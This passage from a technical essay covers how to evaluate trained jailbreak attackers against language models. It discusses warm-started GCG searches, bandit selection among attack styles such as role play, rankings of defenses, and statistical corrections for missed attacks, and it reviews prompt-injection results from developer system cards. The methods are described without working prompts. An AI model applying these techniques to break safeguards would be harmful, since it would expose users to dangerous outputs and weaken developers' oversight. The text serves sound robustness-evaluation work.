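All requests share the same K strings, but the choice of string and the later token changes are specific to each request. Even with 25 strings, choosing one takes only 25 loss computations.

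The table gives results for 50 other HarmBench requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Starting point | Success rate | Median steps to success |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 22% | 340 |
| GCG's default string | 50% | 185 |
| One string trained on all 25 requests | 58% | 197 |
| Random choice from 25 strings | 78% | 122 |
| Lowest loss of 5 strings | 98% | 3 |
| Lowest loss of 25 strings | 100% | 2 |

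Reusing a randomly chosen stored string raised success from 50% to 78%, and choosing the string by its loss raised it to 100%. On this target, the starting loss predicts the number of steps to success well. Across 18 starting points for each request, the median rank correlation between the two was 0.74. On Vicuna-7B, a weaker target, the correlation was only 0.46, but nearly every start succeeded anyway.

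Preparing the 25 strings took about 3.75 GPU-hours. Based on the average step counts that LeVi and colleagues report, the strings save that much compute after about 66 requests. Their average of 212 steps for the default start must exclude failed searches, because half of the searches failed after 500 steps. Counting those failures lowers the break-even point to about 38 requests.

Extra steps do not seem to be enough for the search from the default start to catch up. The preparation adds 250 steps per request when spread over the 50 test requests. LeVi and colleagues gave the default search 500 extra steps, and it still succeeded less often than the search from the prepared start.

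But the searches in this comparison were weak. GCG tried only 16 replacements per step instead of the usual 512, and the differences between starting points shrank when LeVi and colleagues raised this to 64. The benefit also varies with the benchmark. On AdvBench, searches against the same target succeeded on 90% of requests from the default start and 97% from the best of 25 strings.

The success rates also depend on a list of refusal phrases. When LeVi and colleagues had GPT-4 recheck the HarmBench results on Llama-2, the rates they plotted were no higher than about 20%. Most of the 100% success rate apparently came from responses that avoided the refusal phrases without being harmful. They report that the best starting point stayed the same.

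Much of the success may also come from the stored strings themselves, without any search. One string in the set of five, used unchanged, worked on 64% of 25 validation requests, a higher success rate than GCG reached on the test requests after 500 steps from the default start. Evaluators should try every stored string unchanged before attributing success to the search.

### Choosing among specialist attackers

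In *Red-Bandit*, Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025) adapt the choice of attacker but do not refine the prompts. They trained ten specialist attackers from one language model, each for a different style, such as role play or technical terms. The reward depended only on whether a safety classifier rated the specialist's prompt unsafe, so training did not involve the target.

During testing, a bandit algorithm chooses which specialist writes the next prompt. A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks from several options with unknown payoffs, balancing options that have done well against options it has rarely tried. One version, UCB, picks the style i with the highest value of

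$$\bar{x}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the style's average reward so far, $n_i$ is how often the bandit has tried it, and t is the total number of attempts. The second term favors styles with few attempts. Another version, ε-greedy, picks the style with the best average 90% of the time and a random one otherwise.

Each request gets 10 or 20 attempts, and a UCB bandit that started afresh on each request would use the first ten to try each of the ten styles once. Red-Bandit seems to carry feedback over from earlier requests instead, because the bandit improves success even with one attempt per request, when it has no feedback yet on that request. It therefore adapts mainly to the target and reduces the transfer gap more than the amortization gap.

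Ziakas and colleagues measured the bandit's contribution against Llama 3.1 8B, with one attempt and a keyword check:

| | Random style | Style chosen by the bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Model without attack training | 38.5% | 50.9% |
| Trained specialists | 55.8% | 58.7% |

The bandit raised the success rate by 12 percentage points without attack training but by only 3 with it. On a test set of 104 requests, 3 points is three requests, which could be chance. Red-Bandit's high success rates elsewhere, such as 85% of HarmBench requests against Llama-2-7B with 20 attempts, may come more from the trained specialists than from the bandit.

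### Refinement as a diagnostic

Refinement can also show whether a trained attacker is missing successful attacks. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (2018) reveals the amortization gap in this way, using gradient ascent on a single example to improve on the network's one-pass estimate.

When comparing attackers, the evaluator also has to account for the extra attempts a search uses. Suppose a trained attacker breaks 24 of 40 requests with 50 attempts on each. Another 50 attempts per request would let it break two more, but a search that used those attempts to refine the attacker's best prompts would break ten more. At 100 attempts, the attacker alone reaches 65% and the combination reaches 85%. Apart from chance and judge errors, the trained attacker is therefore at least 20 points below what an opponent could achieve with the same number of attempts.

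The 18-point gain that Hu and colleagues measured for Jailbreak-R1 is of this kind.

Refinement can reduce any of the four gaps, including the approximation gap if the search can produce strings that the attacker cannot, so a gain from refinement does not identify the cause of the loss. Comparing the gain on seen and unseen requests helps narrow it down. If refinement adds 20 points on both, leaving requests out of training is probably not the main cause.

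When refinement adds nothing, there are several possible explanations:

- The attacker may already be close to the best that the permitted prompts allow.
- The search may be too short or too weak to improve any prompt.
- The search may be lowering a loss that has little to do with the judge's score.
- The attacker's prompts may be in a region where every small change makes them worse, while better prompts exist elsewhere.

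The evaluator can check for a weak search by taking a prompt that works, replacing a few of its tokens at random and running the search from the damaged version. If the search cannot find a working prompt again, its failure to improve the attacker's prompts is little evidence that those prompts can't be improved. To check for the last explanation, the evaluator has to start some searches from other starting points.

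### Why some cold starts should remain

A GCG search that succeeds after two steps has changed at most two of its 20 tokens. At least half of the successful attacks on Llama-2 in the results for 25 stored strings were therefore close copies of a stored string. A search that starts near a known attack and stops at the first success will mostly find that attack again.

LeVi and colleagues warn that quick successes may all depend on one way of moving the target from refusal to compliance. If a developer then trains the target to resist it, warm-started searches may all fail, and the target will look robust even if other attacks still work. AdvPrompter's prompts failed in this way after Paulus and colleagues trained the targets to refuse them.

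Red-Bandit shows how early results can narrow a search. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, ε-greedy used uncommon dialects in 71% of its attempts, while UCB used them in 10% and used historical scenarios more often. But narrowing does not always reduce success. With ten attempts, UCB succeeded more often than ε-greedy against GPT-4o (93% to 86%) and slightly less often against GPT-4o mini (92% to 94%).

A simple example shows the value of mixing the two kinds of start. Suppose a warm start always succeeds on 70% of requests and never on the rest, while a cold start has a 10% chance on any request. With ten runs per request, the expected success rates are:

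| Warm runs | Cold runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 70% |
| 0 | 10 | 65% |
| 5 | 5 | 82% |
| 1 | 9 | 88% |

In this example, one warm run finds everything that warm starts can find, so the other nine runs are better used as cold starts. Real warm starts vary more, so a few different ones may each find something the others miss.

Not every cold start has to run to the end. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) divides a budget of 500 GCG steps into ten runs of 30 steps, then continues four of them for 50 steps each. An evaluator could use the same schedule with both kinds of start, but should reserve some of the continued runs for cold starts. Warm starts begin with a lower loss, so choosing only by loss after 30 steps could drop every cold start before it has had time to improve.

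Developers have another option because they can keep checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, describes Functional Homotopy, a method that carries a random search through progressively stronger checkpoints. The search can start on an easier version of the target, without relying on attacks found for other requests.

Evaluators should record which starting point produced each success. If cold starts succeed on requests where warm starts fail, starting from the trained attacker is leading the search away from attacks that work. If cold starts add no successes over many runs, evaluators have some reason to rely on warm starts for that target, provided the cold searches are strong enough to succeed on other requests.

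## When the trained attacker is enough

A trained attacker that misses many attacks can still be good enough, because what it has to get right depends on how the evaluator will use the result.

### Following a model through training

Developers often want to know whether each checkpoint of a training run is harder to exploit than the last. A trained attacker is cheap enough to run on all of them. It can underestimate exploitability every time and still show the trend, as long as it underestimates by about the same amount. In this invented example, it does so at first and then stops:

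| Checkpoint | Trained attacker | Stronger search | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| 3 | 30% | 58% | 28 points |

From checkpoint 1 to checkpoint 2, both attacks show a 10-point improvement. From checkpoint 2 to checkpoint 3, the trained attacker shows a 20-point improvement, but 18 of those points come from the wider gap between the two attacks.

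*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles et al., 2020) reports a similar pattern for agents that play the board game Diplomacy. Each agent was tested against two exploiters, which both sampled possible moves and picked the one that seemed to do best against the other players' likely moves. The general-purpose exploiter took its candidate moves and position estimates from networks trained separately from the agent under test. The tailored exploiter used the agent's own estimates and added the agent's own moves to the candidates. As the agents trained, the general-purpose exploiter did worse, but the strongest exploit found hardly changed.

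To check that the gap between the trained attacker and a stronger search is stable, an evaluator can run both on the same random sample of requests at the first checkpoint, at the last one and whenever the training data changes. A small sample will reveal only large changes. Suppose that, in a sample of 100 requests, the search succeeds on 20 that the trained attacker misses, and the attacker succeeds on none that the search misses. The gap is then 20 points, with a standard error of four. If the gaps at two checkpoints are both this uncertain, a change between them must be about 11 points to be distinguishable from chance, or somewhat less if results on the same requests are correlated.

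The evaluator can also let the attacker keep training on each new checkpoint. This keeps the attacker adapted to the target, but the extra training may raise its success rate even if the target has not changed. The evaluator can measure how much of a rise comes from the attacker by also running the newest attacker on an old checkpoint.

### Ranking defenses

An evaluator choosing between defenses needs the trained attacker to rank them as stronger attacks would. The gap between its results and those of stronger attacks matters only if it changes the ranking.

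Limbach and colleagues' results on 40 held-out requests show how a ranking can reverse. The table gives success rates for Jailbreak-R1 and IHO against three defended models. The first four results columns use the StrongREJECT judge at two thresholds, and the last uses the HarmBench judge.

| Defended model | Jailbreak-R1, above 0.8 | IHO, above 0.8 | Jailbreak-R1, above 0.5 | IHO, above 0.5 | IHO, HarmBench |
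|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 17% | 72% | 68% | 100% | 60% |
| Latent adversarial training | 38% | 45% | 88% | 100% | 53% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 45% | 53% | 93% | 100% | 53% |

At the 0.8 threshold, Circuit Breakers looks like the strongest defense against Jailbreak-R1 and the weakest against IHO. Jailbreak-R1 succeeds on 68% of requests against the undefended Llama 3 8B, and Circuit Breakers appears to lower that rate by 51 percentage points. IHO succeeds on 80% of requests against the same undefended model, and the apparent reduction is only eight points, or three requests.

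Jailbreak-R1's order is the harder one to justify. If IHO's successes are real, the Circuit Breakers model is exploitable on most requests, even if another attacker failed to exploit it. But IHO's rates are also lower bounds, so its 45% success rate against latent adversarial training could mean either that the defense is better or that IHO trained less well against it.

Several details also weaken the conclusion that Circuit Breakers is the worst of the three. Only the Circuit Breakers and latent adversarial training models share an underlying model, Llama 3 8B, so only those two defenses can be compared directly. The model with continuous adversarial training is a Llama 2 7B. IHO broke 29 of 40 held-out requests against Circuit Breakers and 18 against latent adversarial training, but on the 60 training requests the counts were 37 and 33, a difference well within chance. With the HarmBench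 judge, the held-out counts were 24 and 21.

Human labels could narrow the difference further. Limbach and colleagues had a person check responses from the Circuit Breakers model but not from either adversarially trained model. The correction lowered attack success on Circuit Breakers especially sharply. The results therefore give good reason to reject the claim that Circuit Breakers is clearly the strongest defense, but they do not show which defense is weakest.

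The reversal also provides little evidence about how much less effective attacks become when requests share one attacker. Limbach and colleagues trained IHO on each target but used the published version of Jailbreak-R1 for all of them, so the reversal could be due to a difference in how well the attackers fit each target.

The eight targets in the experiment form 28 pairs. The two attackers, Jailbreak-R1 and IHO, agree on which model is more exploitable in all 18 pairs that include at least one undefended model, but in only five of the ten pairs in which both models have a defense. An attacker that reliably separates undefended models from defended ones may therefore not help in choosing between two defenses.

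The Diplomacy results also include a reversal. Anthony and colleagues measured the margin by which an exploiter beat six copies of each final agent. Against agents from two of their training methods, the general-purpose exploiter had margins of 0.26 and 0.14, so the second agent looked much less exploitable. The tailored exploiter had margins of 0.36 and 0.41, which made the second agent look more exploitable.

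Before relying on a ranking, an evaluator should run a stronger attack on the defenses that came out best. Choosing the defense with the lowest attack success rate favors robust defenses, but also ones that happen to resist this particular attacker. Checking a few defenses at random could miss the one whose success rate would rise most under the stronger attack. Training a separate attacker on each defense, with the same budget, removes one common cause of wrong rankings.

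### Supplying examples for safety training

Developers can use an attacker's successful prompts to train a model to refuse them. For this, the attacker needs to find many different kinds of working prompt, but a low success rate matters much less.

Suppose a developer needs 3,000 working prompts. Attacker A succeeds on 90% of attempts but uses only three kinds of prompt, while attacker B succeeds on 30% and uses 40 kinds. The developer needs about 3,300 attempts with A and 10,000 with B. At roughly 1.2 seconds per attempt, close to what Limbach and colleagues measured for Inpainting, B takes a little over two hours longer, but training on its prompts would cover far more of the ways the model can fail.

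Counting distinct words is as unreliable here as it is for detecting collapse. When Limbach and colleagues generated Inpainting's prompts in 64 steps instead of eight, their measure of token variety rose from 2.1 to 5.4. The average distance in meaning between prompts, measured on a different scale, rose only from 0.86 to 0.87.

A more direct test is to leave one kind of prompt out of the safety training and then attack the trained model with it. If the model still complies, training on the other kinds did not generalize to this one, and the training examples have to include it too. The developer can also run this test with a second attacker whose prompts were never used for training.

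The developer also has to check that the model still answers harmless requests that resemble the attacks, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Anthropic reports such a test in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), which describes the model and its safety evaluations. The model refused in 89% of runs on 61 malicious coding requests, each run ten times, and helped in 99.8% of runs on 61 permitted requests about similar subjects.

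### Why an old attacker shows false progress

Once a developer has trained a target on an attacker's prompts, that attacker is no longer a good test of the target. If the developer trains the target to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{p \sim A_\theta}\,[\,H(p)\,]$$

the average harm of prompts p from the attacker $A_\theta$, the attacker's score will fall if training works at all. Exploitability depends on $\max_p H(p)$, which can stay the same if even one strong prompt is outside the range of the training examples.

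In the library example, suppose an attacker almost always asks the chatbot to speak as a character in the novel. After the library trains the chatbot to refuse these prompts, the attacker stops succeeding, but a reader who asks for a summary of the last chapter may still learn who the murderer is.

The size of the effect depends on how varied the attacker is. Suppose 95% of its prompts use role play, 5% use other approaches, and each prompt initially works 60% of the time. If training the model lowers the success of role play to 1% and leaves the rest unchanged, the attacker's success per attempt falls from 60% to 4%. An opponent who avoids role play still succeeds 60% of the time. With 100 independent attempts per request, the same attacker would still succeed on about 98% of requests, so testing with many attempts can reveal the remaining weakness. But an attacker that used only role play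 would succeed on about 63% of requests with 100 attempts, and none of those successes would show that other approaches still work.

The training therefore widens the gap between the old attacker and a strong opponent. AdvPrompter's success, for example, fell almost to zero after the target's safety training and recovered to about a third of its original level once the attacker was retrained. Paulus and colleagues say in their abstract that such training can make models more robust against jailbreaking attacks, but in the introduction they limit this claim to their own attack. They suggest that developers could eventually train attacker and target together, so that each adapts to the other.

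Repeated adaptation can also create new weaknesses. In one Diplomacy training run, a checkpoint beat every earlier version of the agent but lost to all later versions by a larger margin than the earlier versions did. Tests against only the earlier versions would have shown improvement and missed this weakness.

### Supporting a claim about the worst case

Before releasing a model, a developer may want to claim that no opponent can get certain kinds of help from it. A trained attacker can support this claim only if it does nearly as well as a dedicated search on every request that matters. The average gap between the two can be small even when the attacker always fails on a few requests where the search succeeds.

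Running a long search on every request would address this directly but may cost too much. A cheaper approach is two-phase sampling, in which the evaluator tests everything with the inexpensive method and then checks a random sample with the expensive one:

1. Run the trained attacker on all n requests.
2. Have people check its reported successes and move false ones to the unbroken group.
3. Choose m requests at random from the unbroken group.
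4. Run the stronger search on each of them and have people check the successes.
5. Add the estimated number of missed successes to the attacker's count.

If the attacker breaks a share p of the requests and the search breaks s of the m sampled ones, the corrected rate is

$$\hat R = p + (1-p)\,\frac{s}{m}$$

Suppose the attacker breaks 400 of 1,000 requests. The evaluator searches on a random 100 of the other 600 and breaks 30. The corrected rate is

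$$0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.30 = 0.58$$

The trained attacker alone would have understated the result by about 18 percentage points. With q = s/m, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat R(1-\hat R)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,q(1-q)\left(\frac{1}{m}-\frac{1}{n(1-p)}\right)} \approx 0.030$$

The term with n reflects the choice of the 1,000 requests, and the rest comes from searching on only 100 of the 600. The 95% interval runs from about 52% to 64%. If the evaluator wants the rate only for these 1,000 requests, the term with n disappears and the standard error is 0.025.

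To reach the same precision without the first phase's large sample, the evaluator would need to run both attacks on about 280 random requests. Roughly 170 of them would need a search, compared with 100 in the two-phase design.

The sample has to be random. If the evaluator picks requests on which the trained attacker came close to succeeding, the search will probably break a larger share of them than of the whole group, and the corrected rate will be too high. The evaluator can still use these near misses by treating them as a separate group, sampling randomly within each group, and weighting each group's result by its size.

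Without the check in step 2, a false success would keep a request out of the second phase. If 40 of the attacker's 400 successes were false, the unbroken group would contain 640 requests. A search that broke 30% of these would give a corrected rate of 55%.

Limbach and colleagues use a similar two-step design when they correct their judge with human labels. They sample more flagged responses from requests that have many, take at least one from every request that has any, and adjust the estimate for the unequal sampling. Unlike the search, which adds successes that the attacker missed, their correction removes false successes.

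### What the corrected rate leaves open

If the search breaks none of the 100 sampled requests, the 95% upper limit on its success rate in the unbroken group is about 3%. This group makes up 60% of the benchmark, so the search would add at most about 1.8 percentage points to the overall rate. To lower that maximum to one point, the evaluator would need about 180 sampled requests without a success.

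The limit applies only to this search with this budget. A longer search, or one that can write different prompts, might succeed on many of the same requests. The corrected rate is still a lower bound on exploitability, apart from sampling and judge errors, because the procedure doesn't account for attacks that both methods miss.

Even for this search, the limit allows up to about 18 of the 1,000 requests to be breakable, and we can't tell from it which ones. If one of them asks for help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people, a small average doesn't make the model safe. The random sample has only a one-in-six chance of including any particular unbroken request.

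The evaluator should therefore search on every high-stakes request and sample only from the rest. Suppose 20 of the 600 unbroken requests are high-stakes. The evaluator spends 20 searches on those and 80 on a random sample of the other 580, so the total is still 100. If the searches break two of the 20 and 24 of the 80, the corrected rate is

$$\frac{400 + 2 + 580 \times 0.30}{1000} = 0.576$$

The overall rate is almost the same as before, but the evaluator now knows that two high-stakes requests are breakable. The evaluator should report these two separately, because they barely affect an average over 1,000 requests.

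One failed search does not show that the model is safe on a high-stakes request either, since another run could succeed. If ten independent runs on one request all fail, the chance of success per run could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Evaluators who want a stronger claim need more runs and more than one kind of search, and even then they can only report that those searches found no successful attack.

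### How developers report trained attackers

Developers' 2026 reports include some of the information needed for this procedure. The most detailed example is Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, which covers prompt injection through material the model reads during a task.

For coding tasks, Anthropic used Shade, a tool from the security company Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and human insight. Gray Swan's attacker trained on 40 scenarios against earlier models, and Anthropic then ran it against newer ones on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario. These are some of the results without additional safeguards:

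| Model, with thinking | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |

Opus 5 looks nearly 13 times as robust as Opus 4.8 when measured by the share of attempts that succeed, but the share of scenarios the attacker broke fell by less than half. Publishing both figures lets readers see this difference, and also that the successes are concentrated in some scenarios. If every scenario had the same 0.56% chance of breaking per attempt, about 27 of the 40 would have broken within 200 attempts, but only 13 did.

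The attacker had already trained on these scenarios, so the results do not include a generalization gap. They may include a transfer gap, since the attacker did not train on Opus 5. If Opus 4.8 was among the earlier models it trained on, part of the improvement could come from the attacker fitting Opus 4.8 better than Opus 5. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and a transferred attacker has some of the same weakness.

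A second phase would attack Opus 5 directly on the 27 scenarios that the transferred attacker failed to break. That is few enough to run a search on every one, and each success would raise the scenario rate by 2.5 points. For earlier releases, Anthropic ran a bug bounty in which people attacked its newest model directly, but it was still setting one up for Opus 5 when it published the card.

Anthropic also reports results from a fixed set of 1,130 attacks that Gray Swan and its partners collected in a competition. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. Anthropic warns that the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are not directly comparable, because competitors could target that model while developing the attacks. The same caution applies to any ranking in which an attacker trained on some of the models but not others.

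The effect of extra attempts can be much larger than in that benchmark. VentureBeat, citing the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), reports that a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface. The success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Reporting only the single-attempt rate would have left out most of the risk from a persistent attacker.

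An attack success rate of zero also needs an upper limit. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (2026) reports that attacks on Opus 5's browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. If these are a random sample of similar scenarios, the 95% upper limit on the share in which attacks succeed is 2.3%. That limit applies only to the same attacker and number of attempts, and a different attacker could do better.

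OpenAI reports in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) that it reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and carried out new rounds of automated attacks with its latest internal attackers. Rerunning old jailbreaks shows whether known weaknesses have returned, but the new rounds are more informative about exploitability, especially if the attackers adapted to Astra itself.

In *Path to Astra*, published the same month, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. How much of this difference reflects a real fall in exploitability depends on the number of attempts per request and on whether the jailbreaks were equally well adapted to both models. An average refusal rate also cannot show whether the requests the model did not refuse include the most dangerous ones.

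### When to retrain the attacker or switch to search

Changes to the target and results from the second phase can both show that a trained attacker is no longer good enough.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has trained the target on the attacker's prompts or added a filter | The attacker fits the old system | Retrain it on the new system |
| Search breaks many missed requests in every category | The attacker is weak against this target | Retrain it, then check a new random sample |
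| Search breaks missed requests mainly in one category | The training requests did not cover that category well | Add similar requests to the training set |
| A retrained attacker still misses requests that search breaks | The attacker rarely or never writes the prompts that work | Use search on those requests |
| A stronger attack changes the order of two defenses | The attacker's gap depends on the defense | Train on each defense and search on both |

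The evaluator needs a new sample of requests to test the retrained attacker. If the evaluator adds the searched requests to the attacker's training set and then tests it on them, its success rate will be weak evidence about the hundreds of requests that nobody searched.

The choice between retraining and search depends partly on how many requests remain. IHO's training used 92,160 target responses, enough to search on 180 requests with a budget of 512 responses each. If only 50 requests remain, searching on all of them takes fewer target responses than training a new attacker and gives a separate result for each request. If thousands remain, retraining will probably take fewer, and the evaluator can use the second phase to check how much the new attacker still misses.
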